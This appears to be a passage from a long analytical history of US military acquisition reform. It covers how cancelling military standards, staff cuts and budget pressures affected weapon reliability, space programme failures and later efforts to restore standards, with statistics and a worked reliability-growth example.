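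The early evaluations still required many design documents. In the late 1990s independent researchers began finding vulnerabilities in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better than unevaluated ones. The member countries eventually decided that the detailed examinations brought no benefit, and switched to narrowly defined security features with specific tests for each. In 2014 the American scheme stopped evaluating operating systems as a whole, because the extra security did not justify the cost.

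Most of the evaluated products had modest ratings, so their failures are weak evidence about A1 systems. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) argued that Multics, a 1970s system that later earned a B2 rating, was more secure than the systems in use in 2002. Schell had promoted Multics within the Air Force and helped write the Orange Book, so he was not a neutral judge. But if he and Karger were right, buyers gave up better security when they chose cheaper and newer products.

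### Why aviation kept its software standard

Civil aviation has kept a strict software standard since the early 1980s. RTCA, a private body whose committees include manufacturers and regulators, publishes DO-178, which sorts aircraft software into five levels by how much harm a failure could cause. Software that could bring down an aircraft needs the most testing and documentation, while software whose failure would not affect safety needs almost none. The standard mainly checks whether software meets its stated requirements, so it offers less protection when those requirements are wrong.

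DO-178 has survived mainly because regulators back it. An airline cannot legally carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft, and aviation authorities accept compliance with DO-178 as a basis for approving the aircraft's software. A manufacturer can propose another method, but it can't undercut its rivals by skipping the work, and an airline can't waive the requirement in return for a lower price. The standard also lets manufacturers choose the programming language, so they could keep following it as their tools changed.

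Boeing chose Ada for its airliners anyway. It had struggled with a variety of languages on earlier models, and in 1985 it began working with its suppliers to settle on one. They tested compilers together and shared their experience through meetings and a newsletter. Ada made up 70 percent of the code developed for the Boeing 777, a larger share than it ever reached in the Pentagon's weapons. Some suppliers had trouble with immature compilers and too little training. Boeing found no correlation between the language a system used and the number of problems it had.

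## Weapon reliability after the reform, 1996 to 2008

The services' claimed savings of $29 billion did not include the cost of keeping weapons running, which depends heavily on how often they break down. A Defense Science Board task force investigated failed operational tests in 2007 and found that poor reliability was the main shortcoming, but it was much less certain that the reform was the cause.

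### How often new weapons met their requirements

Before a major weapon goes into full production, troops test it in conditions that resemble combat. Evaluators judge its operational effectiveness, which is whether it can do its job when it is working, and its operational suitability, which is whether the forces can keep it working. Suitability also covers matters such as training, safety and spare parts. Reliability has its own numerical requirement, often a minimum mean time between failures (MTBF).

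The Department of Defense's *DOD Guide for Achieving Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability* (2005) contains the best-known comparison from before and after the reform. In operational tests, 41 percent of systems met their reliability requirements from 1985 to 1990, but only 20 percent did from 1996 to 2000. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes these as tests of the largest programmes, generally those expected to cost more than $365 million to develop or $2.19 billion to buy.

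The guide refers only to "some defense systems", and these may not be representative. Its data came from a 2001 briefing by the Army's evaluators, so Army systems may dominate. The two periods also include different kinds of test, some of which may have been harder to pass. Even if the fall was as steep as it looks, most systems in the data were already missing their requirements in the 1980s, when milspecs applied in full.

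Other counts cover only the years after the reform began. The Defense Science Board found that only a third of the large Army systems tested between 1997 and 2006 had met their reliability requirements. The Navy's results look better, but they measure suitability rather than reliability itself. In 264 operational tests between fiscal 1999 and May 2007, Navy systems proved suitable an average of 67.4 percent of the time and effective 85.6 percent. The National Research Council later cited the Navy's chart as evidence of declining reliability, although the chart plots only effectiveness and suitability.

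The broadest count comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses. *Reliability Survey of Military Acquisition Systems* (Bell, Avery and Wells) reported that 56 percent of the systems tested from 1997 to 2013 met their reliability requirements, with no improvement over time. That is hard to reconcile with a pass rate of 20 percent in the late 1990s. If only a fifth of all systems had passed then, later systems would have had to do far better to bring the average to 56 percent, and the survey would have shown an improvement.

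| Period | What the count covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Operational tests of selected systems | 41% met reliability requirement |
| 1996–2000 | Operational tests of selected systems | 20% met reliability requirement |
| 1997–2006 | Large Army systems | About 33% met reliability requirement |
| 1997–2013 | Systems across the services | 56% met reliability requirement |
| 1999–2007 | 264 Navy tests | 67.4% suitable |

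### Why another count shows far fewer failures

The National Research Council also reports that 30 percent of 170 systems evaluated since 1985 had not demonstrated their reliability requirements, which implies that 70 percent had. This seems to contradict most of the figures above. The 30 percent figure came from a workshop presentation by Pentagon officials and covers systems overseen by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office that Congress created in 1983 to report independently on operational tests.

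The most likely explanation is that the 30 percent is actually the share of systems found unsuitable. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to its fiscal 2004 report puts the share of systems found less than suitable since 1983 at about 30 percent, or 36 of 126. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Cost of Unsuitability* gives a similar share, more than a quarter, for 1984 to 2006.

A system can miss its reliability requirement and still be suitable. If a radio is required to average 500 hours between failures but averages only 450, an evaluator may reasonably decide that troops can accept the shortfall. According to the National Research Council, half of the 52 systems that DOT&E evaluated between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability requirements, but only 30 percent were unsuitable.

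The counts also differ in how often they include the same system. In its reports to Congress, DOT&E judges a system as it approaches full production. A count of tests may cover one system several times and include early tests it failed before engineers fixed it.

DOT&E's reports suggest that results got worse. The office found 7 of 14 systems unsuitable in fiscal 2004. Its *State of Reliability* (2010), a memorandum to the Pentagon's buyers, adds 4 of 8 in 2007 and 2 of 6 in 2008. The total is 13 of 28, or 46 percent, compared with a long-run average of 25 to 30 percent. The numbers are small, and the office was citing these years to show that there was a problem, but they also indicate a decline, as the guide's comparison does. Reliability probably did decline after the mid-1990s, though a fall from 41 to 20 percent may exaggerate the change.

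### How repeated testing raises reliability

Engineers can rarely predict everything that will go wrong with a new weapon, especially when parts interact, so they test early versions until something fails, work out the cause, change the design and test again. This method is called reliability growth. The services adopted it in the 1970s on industry's advice, and in 1980 the Pentagon wrote it into a military standard on reliability, MIL-STD-785B. According to the Defense Science Board, programmes that used the method between 1980 and 1988 increased their mean time between failures (MTBF) fourfold on average.

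James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, described the usual pattern in 1964. He divided the total hours of testing by the total number of failures to get a cumulative MTBF. As testing continued and engineers fixed the causes of failure, this figure tended to rise as a power of the test time:

Cumulative MTBF at time T = cumulative MTBF at time T₀ × (T / T₀)^α

The growth exponent, α, measures how effectively the programme removes causes of failure. If nobody fixes anything, α is zero and the MTBF does not change.

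The cumulative figure understates how reliable the equipment has become, because it still includes early failures whose causes the engineers have since removed. The total number of failures by time T is T divided by the cumulative MTBF, so it grows in proportion to T^(1−α). Differentiating this gives the rate at which new failures are arriving, and the inverse of that rate is the current MTBF:

Current MTBF = cumulative MTBF / (1 − α)

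Suppose a vehicle has a cumulative MTBF of 10 hours after 100 hours of testing, and its growth exponent is 0.3.

| Test hours | Failures so far | Cumulative MTBF | Current MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 hours | 14.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 hours | 28.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 251 | 39.8 hours | 56.9 hours |

If the programme stops testing at 1,000 hours, it saves 9,000 hours of test time but fields a vehicle that breaks down twice as often. Over 100,000 hours of use, the fleet will have about 3,500 failures instead of 1,750. The army will need more spare parts and mechanics to repair the extra failures, and more vehicles to cover for those out of action.

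With this exponent, each doubling of the MTBF takes about ten times as much testing, which makes testing an inefficient way to fix a poor design. The vehicle would need about 6,500 hours of testing to reach a current MTBF of 50 hours. If its designers had made it twice as reliable at the start, it would need only about 650. The Defense Science Board wanted programmes to design for reliability from the start, and warned that "no amount of testing" would make up for a badly planned reliability programme.

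Duane's formula was fitted to past programmes, and a new programme may not follow it. It works only if engineers fix the problems they find and the tests resemble real use. Programmes often met neither condition. The task force found that developers frequently discovered reliability problems but had no time or money to fix them before the operational test. DOT&E reported that reliability was typically two to four times worse in operational tests than in developmental tests, and sometimes more than ten times. A vehicle that reached 57 hours on the developer's test track might therefore reach only 14 to 28 with troops.

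A contractor could also make a weapon look more reliable by the way it counted failures. In 2007, five years after the decision to produce it, the Air Force's Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile, a cruise missile, was less than 60 percent reliable. The contractor had been removing failures from its calculation once it thought it had fixed them. DOT&E compared this to judging how likely a driver is to speed by counting only the unpaid tickets. The Pentagon stopped buying the missile until the contractor had corrected the faults and the way it calculated reliability.

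Predictions made without testing could be even less accurate. An Army supplier predicted that a ground sensor for use in cities would run for 4,187 hours between serious failures. The Army required 105 hours, and in a 2009 test the sensor ran for only 25.

In the mid-to-late 1990s, most programmes outside Navy and Air Force aviation gave up growth testing and relied on a single test near the end of development to demonstrate the required mean time between failures. The Defense Science Board judged from 35 years of experience that such tests did not produce acceptable reliability unless a strong growth programme came first. A system's design is largely fixed by the time of a late test, so changes cost more, and the National Research Council notes that they can introduce new problems.

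### What unreliable weapons cost to support

Developing a weapon accounts for a small part of what it costs over its life. DOT&E compared four kinds of system.

| Type of system | Development | Purchase | Operation and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter aircraft | 9% | 30% | 62% |
| Helicopters | 6% | 29% | 64% |
| Ground systems | 4% | 24% | 73% |
| Surface ships | 1% | 31% | 68% |

A programme that cuts reliability testing takes its savings from the smallest of these budgets and risks adding to the largest.

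The F-22 fighter shows how poor reliability can add costs years into production. GAO reviewed 11 weapon systems in 2008 and found that quality problems had caused billions of dollars in overruns and years of delay. In a passage that the National Research Council quotes, GAO reported that after seven years of F-22 production, the Air Force had to budget an unplanned $400 million to correct quality problems and help the aircraft reach its required reliability. Two years later, DOT&E put the cost of making the F-22 acceptably reliable at $700 million, a figure that may include later work.

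Other programmes had to resolve suitability problems before production. The V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, needed five more years of development and over $1 billion to do so, according to the Defense Science Board.

In January 2009 Charles McQueary, then the director of DOT&E, estimated what the Navy would have saved if two versions of its Seahawk helicopter, the HH-60H and the MH-60S, had been more reliable. According to the National Research Council, raising the mean time to failure by 2.4 hours would have saved $592.3 million over 20 years on one version, and raising it by 3.6 hours would have saved $107.2 million on the other. These estimates depend on how many helicopters the Navy flies, how often it flies them and what each repair costs.

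The Defense Science Board also cited Army studies in which almost 90 percent of the cost of sustaining a system was directly correlated with its reliability. A case study by the Logistics Management Institute, a consultancy that works for the government, suggested that a programme could cut its support costs by about 35 percent if it spent twice the price of one production unit on reliability. If each vehicle cost $5 million and the fleet cost $2 billion to support, the programme would spend $10 million to save about $700 million.

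Returns this high probably don't apply to every programme. The Logistics Management Institute studied major combat systems, whose support costs are large enough to repay a big investment. According to the National Research Council, DOT&E's own analysis in 2007 found returns between 2 to 1 and 128 to 1, with an average of 15 to 1. A manager can't count on the average when results vary so widely. DOT&E also acknowledged that a sturdier system weighs more and is more expensive.

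Even a return of 2 to 1 should have persuaded the Pentagon to keep testing. But the programme manager has to pay for testing out of the development budget, while the savings appear years later in a maintenance budget that someone else controls. Similarly, DOT&E warned that contractors would not offer reliable products if a rival could win with a cheaper bid that left out the reliability engineering.

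More money for repairs could not always make up for poor reliability. A small Army drone was supposed to fly for an average of 23 hours between serious failures, but in 2009 it averaged 1.5 hours. DOT&E calculated that a brigade would need 129 spare drones to keep up its operations, which was impractical.

These estimates show that unreliability is expensive, whatever its cause, but not how much of the reform's savings on purchases was offset by higher support costs. To work that out, analysts would have to know how reliable the same equipment would have been under the old rules.

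### Whether the reform was to blame

The Defense Science Board did not settle on one explanation. It wrote that the loss of growth testing "may not be a direct result" of acquisition reform, and might instead reflect the loss of experienced staff and short-sighted attempts to save money. In the same report, it wrote that cancelling many milspecs without adequate commercial replacements had harmed weapons development. But it thought many of the bad decisions of the previous 15 years would probably have happened without most of the reforms.

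Officials did not always include the task force's caveat when they presented its findings. In *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (2008), DiPetto, a senior Pentagon testing official, told a defence industry conference that the way the Pentagon carried out acquisition reform had been "detrimental" to reliability. His slides left out the caveat. Pete Adolph, the task force's chairman, repeated it five months later at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (*Acquisition of Major Weapons Systems by the Department of Defense*, 2009).

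Part of the disagreement is over what counts as the reform. Besides retreating from milspecs, acquisition reform reduced government oversight and, according to the task force, cut some of the government's testing staff. Someone who counts those changes as part of the reform will blame it for more than someone who considers only the retreat from milspecs.

#### Cancelled standards

The case against the cancellations rests largely on MIL-STD-785B, the reliability standard that recommended growth testing. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1998, but many programmes had already dropped the practice by then. The National Research Council adds that industry went on following the standard's procedures, so the cancellation can't explain much of the change. The waiver rule may have mattered more, because it had discouraged buyers from imposing such standards since 1994. A contractor that follows a standard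 voluntarily can also leave out the expensive parts.

The standard also had flaws. Critics said it assumed that only about 30 percent of a system's reliability would come from design choices and 70 percent from growth during testing. By Duane's arithmetic, relying mostly on testing is the more expensive approach. DOT&E thought the standard required contractors to complete a list of tasks but not to find and remove causes of failure throughout the product's life.

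The loss of written guidance went beyond one document. One organisation told the Defense Science Board that 80 percent of its technical handbooks had become outdated in ten years. The task force accepted that buyers had often applied the old standards without adapting them. But it valued the standards as a record of past mistakes, much as the board had in 1977.

In its 2008 review, GAO gave the cancellations less weight. Major contractors had adopted commercial quality standards by then, but problems persisted. GAO blamed poor engineering practice, particularly in analysing requirements, designing and testing. This suggests that commercial quality standards weren't enough to make weapons reliable, but it doesn't show that MIL-Q-9858A would have done better.

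Aircraft are the most useful comparison because most Navy and Air Force aircraft programmes kept growth testing after the reform, yet many still failed on reliability in their operational tests. The task force blamed weak initial requirements, the closure of some reliability offices, outdated guidance and failure to fix the problems found in testing. Growth testing was not enough without people to act on the results. In Duane's terms, a programme that tests for thousands of hours without fixing anything has a growth exponent of zero.

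#### Staff cuts

Congress ordered cuts in the acquisition workforce every year from fiscal 1996 to 1999. Adolph told the Senate Armed Services Committee that many of the services' buying organisations had cut much more than required, and that some had cut their support organisations by up to 60 percent.

The Defense Science Board gives examples of the staff cuts. One weapons-buying centre had 50 reliability engineers in 1997 and 5 in 2007. Between 1991 and 2007, the number of soldiers doing developmental testing for the Army fell from 1,836 to 61, and the number of civilian employees fell from 5,610 to 3,076. The number of contractor staff rose from 3,072 to 4,599, but the board's task force worried that contractors came and went with the workload and took their experience with them. The Air Force's aeronautical engineering staff fell by 59 percent in 15 years.

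Reliability engineers write contract requirements, plan growth testing and check whether contractors have fixed the faults. In one large programme shared by several services, the first contract contained no suitability requirements. The system's software later crashed so often in its operational test that the testers gave up. An experienced engineer would probably have noticed the missing requirements, even without a milspec as a reminder.

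A comparison of the services gives this explanation some tentative support. The Navy cut its developmental testers by only 10 percent and kept them directly involved in testing, while the Army cut far more and had worse results. But the Navy's figure measures suitability and the Army's measures reliability, so part of the gap between 67 and 33 percent comes from the different measures. Ships and aircraft also fail in different ways from tanks and radios.

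#### Complexity and requirements

Weapons also became more complex in these years, with more software and more connections to other systems. More parts and connections mean more ways to fail, so reliability might have fallen under the old rules too. But the Department of Defense points out that makers of computers, electronics and cars often made their products both more complex and more reliable. The added complexity made engineers' work harder while the Pentagon was employing fewer of them.

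Harder requirements could produce the same test results. If the Army raises its requirement from 50 hours between failures to 100, a vehicle that runs for 75 hours goes from passing to failing without becoming less reliable. The Department of Defense lists unrealistically high requirements among the reasons systems fall short. The pass rates don't show how often this happened.

#### Short-term budgets

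The Pentagon put other goals ahead of reliability on the F-22 for reasons unrelated to milspecs. According to GAO, as quoted by the National Research Council, the Pentagon bore most of the programme's financial risk and decided to spend the development money mainly on other requirements. The Air Force had awarded the development contract in 1991, three years before Perry's memorandum.

According to the Defense Science Board, the officials who certified systems as ready for operational testing also usually knew of major shortcomings but rarely delayed the test. Money was tight, keeping equipment running was a low priority, and after 2001 commanders wanted new equipment quickly. A failed test had limited consequences. The Pentagon cancelled none of the 52 systems that DOT&E reported on between 2006 and 2011, although half had missed their reliability requirements.

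These pressures existed before the reform, which helps explain why 59 percent of the systems tested from 1985 to 1990 failed. They can explain a later decline only if they grew stronger or met less resistance. The reform may have weakened that resistance, because an engineer who wanted more testing could no longer point to a mandatory standard.

#### What the timing suggests

The National Research Council estimates that major weapons take 10 to 15 years to develop. Systems that reached operational testing between 1996 and 2000 therefore probably began development in the 1980s, when the old standards still applied. The reform could have shortened their final testing but could hardly have shaped their basic design. So the most striking evidence of a decline comes from systems that spent most of their development under the old rules.

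Most systems designed in the late 1990s would have reached testing after 2005. If cancelling standards had done great harm, test results should have fallen further around then. Bell and colleagues found no improvement between 1997 and 2013, but reported no further decline either. A steady pass rate is weak evidence against great harm, because other changes may have hidden it.

Bell and colleagues examined what happened when the Pentagon began demanding reliability plans again after 2008. In a 2013 survey, 14 of 24 programmes with reliability growth curves met their requirements in operational tests, compared with 9 of 14 programmes without them. Some programmes had drawn a curve only because DOT&E asked for one. By contrast, among programmes that set a reliability standard for entering the operational test, 13 of the 15 that met the standard passed the test, and all seven that missed it failed.

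The entry standard may not have caused the better results, since a system that works well in one test will usually work well in the next. But the survey suggests that a written plan does little unless someone checks the equipment against it and holds back programmes that fall short. That fits the aircraft evidence and makes staff losses and budget pressure more convincing as main causes than the loss of the documents. Cancelling standards probably made matters worse, because inexperienced staff need written guidance more than the people they replace do.

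#### What data would separate the causes

A better answer would need records for individual programmes. These would have to show which standards the contract imposed, how many reliability engineers worked on the programme, how long it spent on growth testing, how much money it had for fixes, how large its software was and when its main design decisions were made. They would also have to give the measured MTBF of both the new weapon and the equipment it replaced, so that analysts would not mistake a harder requirement for a less reliable weapon.

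Analysts could compare similar weapons that entered development in the same years. If programmes with waivers to use MIL-STD-785B did better than others with equally large staffs, that would suggest the cancellations hurt reliability. If reliability fell mainly where offices had lost their engineers, whatever the contract required, staff cuts would be the better explanation. Managers who obtained a waiver may already have cared more about reliability, so the comparison would also have to account for their earlier records. Repair records would show whether the differences lasted once the weapons were in service.

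## Which military standards came back, and what is being cut again

The Air Force's space programmes returned to mandatory standards after a series of expensive failures. Elsewhere, the Pentagon restored a few military specifications and relied on private bodies to fill most of the gaps. Since 2025 the Pentagon has again been removing rules and favouring commercial products, and it has cut the staff of its operational test office by about half.

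### Launch failures and the contracts behind the satellites

In August 1998 a Titan IV rocket carrying a spy satellite exploded 41 seconds after lift-off from Cape Canaveral. It was one of three government Titan IV launches that failed within a year and a half, at a total cost of nearly $3 billion, according to an Air Force news release carried in Spaceflight Now's *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999). Boeing's new Delta III rocket also failed on two commercial launches. A review led by Larry Welch, a retired general, recommended that the government make clear who was accountable for each mission's success and supervise the next generation of rockets more closely.

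Investigators disagreed about whether cost-cutting was to blame. An independent panel found that Lockheed Martin's space and missile division skimped on quality controls to save money, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. But Boeing (1999) reported that the committee examining its failures concluded that cost and schedule pressures played no part. The committee blamed weak design processes and poor communication among designers and between designers and the factory. The Titan IV first flew in 1989, so milspec reform can't have shaped its original design, though it may have affected how carefully people built and checked later rockets.

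The reform had a more direct effect on satellites, through a type of contract called total system performance responsibility. The term originally meant that the contractor had to make sure the whole system worked. A study for the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the government on space, describes how it came to mean that the contractor controlled the programme as long as it met a few high-level performance requirements (Lewis, Hastings and colleagues, *Acquisition Reform Regimes on Their Own Terms*, 2019). Officials called this "insight, not oversight".

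This took the preference for performance specifications to an extreme. It is a risky way to buy satellites, because the government spends most of the money before launch and can't repair a satellite afterwards. By the time the government can check whether the satellite works, it is too late to change how it was built.

The usual example is SBIRS-High, a set of satellites for detecting missile launches. A GAO official told senators in 2003 that its estimated development cost had risen from $1.8 billion to $4.4 billion. According to a former official quoted by Lewis and colleagues, the government's own programme manager said at a 2002 meeting that the contract had given him no warning of the contractor's growing technical and cost problems.

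Staff cuts encouraged these contracts. A House report proposed cutting the acquisition workforce by 25 percent, partly because simpler procedures would need fewer people, and the final law cut it by 15 percent. The Air Force then used the cuts to justify relying more on contractors. GAO's *Space and Missile Defense Acquisitions* (2011) says the contracts in turn led the government to greatly reduce its number of cost estimators and systems engineers. With fewer engineers, the Air Force was less able to take back control when a programme got into trouble.

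### The Young panel

In 2002 Peter Teets, the Air Force under secretary responsible for space, asked for an outside review. Its chairman was Thomas Young, a former president of the defence contractor Martin Marietta, who had also chaired the 1999 panel on Lockheed Martin. In the Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003), Young's task force gave five reasons for rising costs and delays:

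- Managers had put cost ahead of mission success.
- Cost estimates were unrealistically low.
- Requirements grew without control.
- The government had lost much of its ability to manage programmes.
- Contractors had failed to follow proven practices on some programmes.

The task force's list did not include the loss of milspecs. The closest item was the government's loss of management ability, which the task force attributed partly to acquisition reform, particularly total system performance responsibility. It thought the reform had badly undervalued the government's systems engineers. Many programme managers also stayed for less than two years, so no one could hold them responsible for a satellite that took a decade to build.

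The task force found that most programmes could expect costs to grow by 50 to 100 percent from the day the contract was signed. In recent competitions, the company already doing the work had lost more than 90 percent of the time, because it knew what the work really cost while challengers could bid optimistically. The government then often cut the budget to match the winning bid. The Defense Science Board recommended budgeting at a level with an 80 percent chance of being enough, including a reserve of 20 to 25 percent for development programmes. Teets agreed in principle but doubted that the money would be available.

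Young told senators that the root causes lay in the 1990s. His testimony, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Space Acquisition Policies and Processes* (2004), lists acquisition reform as one of six, along with shrinking budgets, a greater willingness to take risks, mergers among contractors, many new requirements, and a commercial space market that never grew as expected. The Pentagon had counted on commercial customers to help support the companies that built its rockets. Few of those customers appeared, unlike in electronics, and the government had to provide extra money for the new rockets.

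### How the space centre brought standards back

The Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center in Los Angeles bought most of the Pentagon's satellites and rockets. In 2003 its commander, Brian Arnold, ordered his staff to use more specifications and standards when they asked for bids. That November he told the Senate that the centre was going "back to basics", which included restoring milspecs where appropriate, taking responsibility for total system performance back from contractors, and retraining engineers.

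A policy letter of 11 July 2006 set out the first formal rules, and the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Specifications and Standards (S&S)* (2009) made them a permanent instruction. According to Davis's presentation to an industry conference, the centre's list of compliance standards had 68 documents by 2013. They included military, international and industry standards, and some the centre had written itself.

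According to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Specifications and Standards (S&S)* (2015), a design or testing standard had to address something that had caused failures, delays or excessive rework, or was likely to, to get onto the list. Specialists could draw on any source, including milspecs the Pentagon had cancelled. The centre reviewed the list at least once a year and considered removing standards that no longer met a critical need.

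Each programme then had to decide how to treat each document on the list. It could use the standard unchanged, adapt it, replace it with another, accept the contractor's own procedures, rely on an existing plan or set of data, or declare the standard irrelevant. A programme that departed from a standard had to record its reasons and get the agreement of the centre's engineering directorate. Contractors could also propose alternatives that met the intent of a standard.

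In 1977 the Defense Science Board had asked managers to tailor milspecs in much the same way, but few did. The space centre made tailoring more practical by starting with 68 documents instead of tens of thousands. It also gave the decision to two offices, so a programme manager who wanted to save money by dropping a test had to persuade engineers who were not responsible for the programme's budget. Johnson-Roth and Tosney (2011), in guidance for the Aerospace Corporation, went further and matched the standards to the risk each mission could accept, so that a cheap experimental satellite would not have to meet every requirement for a critical one.

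It is hard to tell how much the restored standards helped. Arnold told the Senate that the military had made 32 successful launches in a row, but nearly all of those rockets must have been ordered before his 2003 memorandum. He gave some credit to closer supervision and independent reviews before launch. Chance may also have contributed. Historically, 94 to 95 percent of launches had succeeded, and at that rate 32 launches in a row would succeed 14 to 19 percent of the time.

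Later evidence on parts is discouraging but inconclusive. In 2011 GAO reviewed 21 space and missile defence programmes at the Pentagon and NASA and found that all had suffered from poor-quality parts. One problem cost at least $250 million and delayed a launch by about two years. Most programmes had begun before the agencies tightened their policies, and the newer ones were not far enough along to show whether the policies worked. The agencies had not kept the historical data needed for a comparison.

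Strict standards also miss some faults. A NASA presentation on mission failures traced serious problems on at least four missions to a single manufacturing flaw in parts that met the equivalent of the strictest milspecs. Buyers who relied on the specification had no reason to look for a flaw it didn't cover.

GAO thought the Air Force was neglecting a different problem. At the 2003 hearing Robert Levin, a GAO director, objected that the new space policy still let programmes start before their main technologies worked. He predicted that TSAT, a planned laser communications satellite, would face unreasonable expectations about cost and schedule. Teets replied that waiting for proven technology would keep satellites from advancing. The Pentagon later cancelled TSAT, and more standards would not have made its lasers ready sooner.

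### The correction of 2008 and 2009

Outside space programs, the correction focused on reliability after the test failures of the previous decade. In July 2008 the Pentagon's chief buyer ordered each service to adopt a reliability policy. According to DOT&E, the services had to set reliability requirements that fitted the budget, evaluate reliability during design, track it through each phase of development, and consider paying contractors for better results. The Pentagon also wrote model contract language and began rebuilding its staff of reliability specialists. DOT&E gained 22 permanent positions and assigned four of them to work with the Joint Staff while requirements were still being written.

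DOT&E worked with industry on a private reliability standard, GEIA-STD-0009, instead of bringing back MIL-STD-785B, which the Pentagon had cancelled in 1998. The American National Standards Institute certified the new standard in November 2008. It was voluntary until a buyer wrote it into a contract. It describes what a reliability programme should achieve and leaves the contractor to choose the methods, whereas MIL-STD-785B listed tasks. It also relies on the buyer to know whether those methods are good.

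The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 created senior Pentagon posts for estimating costs, developmental testing, systems engineering and investigating failing programmes. It also required independent assessments of whether new technologies were ready. Most of these measures restored staff and checks, and let the Pentagon choose which standards to use.

Congress was reacting mainly to rising costs. Lewis and colleagues reproduce figures from the Institute for Defense Analyses for average growth in the cost of developing and buying each weapon, grouped by the policies in force at the time.

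| Period | Average growth in unit cost |
|---|---|
| 1970–1982 | 32% |
| 1983–1989 | 19% |
| 1990–1993 | 36% |
| 1994–2000 | 66% |
| 2001–2009 | 19% |

The institute found no statistically significant effect from acquisition reform. A few disastrous programmes could have caused the high average for 1994 to 2000, and most programmes spent years under more than one set of rules. The table is still a reason to suspect that the reform made costs harder to control, and the experience of SBIRS-High suggests how.

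Costs seem to have improved after the 2009 law. GAO found that programmes started under the new rules became cheaper between 2016 and 2017, while most programmes became more expensive. Lewis and colleagues warn that the Pentagon had cancelled many programmes around 2009 and 2011 and started fewer new ones, so the improvement may be partly because it chose projects more cautiously.

Reliability improved less clearly. DOT&E found 2 of the 8 systems it reported on in fiscal 2008 unsuitable for combat, a smaller share than the year before, but said it would take time to establish a trend. Bell and colleagues, whose survey ended in 2013, found no improvement.

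By 2015 the Pentagon's written policy was fairly strict again, but the Pentagon was not yet applying it well. Every programme manager had to plan for reliability growth, and each programme had to document the reasons for its reliability requirements. The National Research Council still knew of requirements that were technically impossible, or that nobody could measure or test. It acknowledged that some of its recommendations partly repeated existing rules, and said it had included them to encourage "more conscientious implementation".

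### Fewer than a dozen

In 2010 the Defense Standardization Council, a group of senior officials, began checking whether the Pentagon still had adequate standards in areas such as quality, reliability, manufacturing and logistics. Rumours spread that hundreds of cancelled milspecs would return. Saunders replied in 2011 that the review might replace some private standards with government ones, but probably fewer than a dozen. The Pentagon had replaced 112 government documents with private standards in fiscal 2009, so a dozen reinstatements would barely have slowed the shift to private standards.

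Saunders thought some private standards were inadequate because committees had phrased requirements as advice, which a buyer can't enforce in a contract. The reformers had wanted them written this way to give contractors freedom. By October 2013 his deputy, Lowell (2013), was listing the first areas where the Pentagon needed standards "to restore discipline and consistency". They included systems engineering, technical reviews, configuration management (tracking design changes), logistics and manufacturing management.

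Most of these subjects were covered by the management and manufacturing standards that Perry had reduced to guidance. Those standards cover work that a buyer can't easily judge from the finished product. For example, testing a radio doesn't show whether its maker has kept accurate records of every design change, and the military may need those records twenty years later.

In most of these areas, the Pentagon worked with industry to write private standards that it could put in contracts. The Defense Standardization Program Journal (2015) describes several of them.

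| Subject | Cancelled milspec | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | MIL-STD-785B | GEIA-STD-0009 |
| Manufacturing management | MIL-STD-1528A | SAE AS6500 |
| Configuration management | MIL-STD-973 | EIA-649 in 2000, then EIA-649-1 for defence contracts |
| Systems engineering, reviews and audits | Older military standards | Two IEEE standards |

The first round of replacements was not enough. In configuration management, for example, the Pentagon had a private substitute as soon as it cancelled the milspec, but it later needed a second document that set out requirements for defence contracts.

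A few documents returned as military standards. The reform had turned two of them into guidance handbooks: MIL-STD-1568, on preventing corrosion in aerospace weapons, and MIL-STD-46855, on designing equipment for the people who use it. Both appear as standards again in the Department of Defense's (2017) list of design standards. The list marks only some documents as mandatory, including those on system safety and parts management. The quality standard MIL-Q-9858A stayed cancelled.

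Around 2022 the Pentagon still had 28,559 active standardisation documents, of which 8,172 were private standards, according to the Defense Standardization Program's *State of the DSP*. The number of private standards had grown by less than a tenth since late 1996. The programme said the costs of committee work and of access to the documents were still obstacles. It also had 3,772 documents overdue for review, far fewer than before.

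Private standards can also lapse. One of the two IEEE (2015) standards became inactive in March 2025, a little over ten years after its approval. Its contents remained available to defence buyers because the international body ISO had adopted it in 2019. ISO has since published a new edition as *Systems and software engineering* (2026). When the Pentagon relies on a private standard, it has to track who maintains it and which version its contracts cite.

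### Commercial products first, again

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed two executive orders that revived the preference for commercial products. One directed the Pentagon to consider commercial solutions first and to remove unnecessary buying rules. The other, which covered all federal agencies, required contracting officers to get a senior official's approval before seeking a custom-made product, and to support the request with market research. Perry had required permission to cite a military document. The second order instead required permission to seek the custom product itself, which is closer to what the Packard Commission proposed in 1986.

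The first order also directed the Pentagon to consider cancelling major programmes that were more than 15 percent over cost or behind schedule, or that could not meet a key performance requirement. If officials enforce this, a failed test could have more serious consequences than it did between 2006 and 2011, when the Pentagon cancelled none of the systems that fell short.

In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, abolished the Joint Staff's process for approving the services' requirements for new weapons. They wanted to remove reviews and certifications that added little value, and to let each service decide more of its own needs. The change directly addressed the problem of unusual requirements, which Perry's memorandum had left unsolved. But DOT&E had used the same process in 2008 to involve reliability experts early, so the services will now have to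 provide that expertise themselves.

That November Hegseth announced a broader reorganisation and said the Pentagon should be willing to buy an "85 percent solution" and improve it later. The JDAM bomb kit, whose contractors could trade performance for a lower price, is a good precedent. The approach depends on knowing which 15 percent is missing, and independent testing is one of the main ways to find out.

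Hegseth had already reduced that testing in May 2025, when he ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and the Pentagon expected to save about $300 million a year. Critics in Congress, including Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee important programmes properly. The services still run their own operational tests, but unlike DOT&E, they also want the programmes they test to continue.

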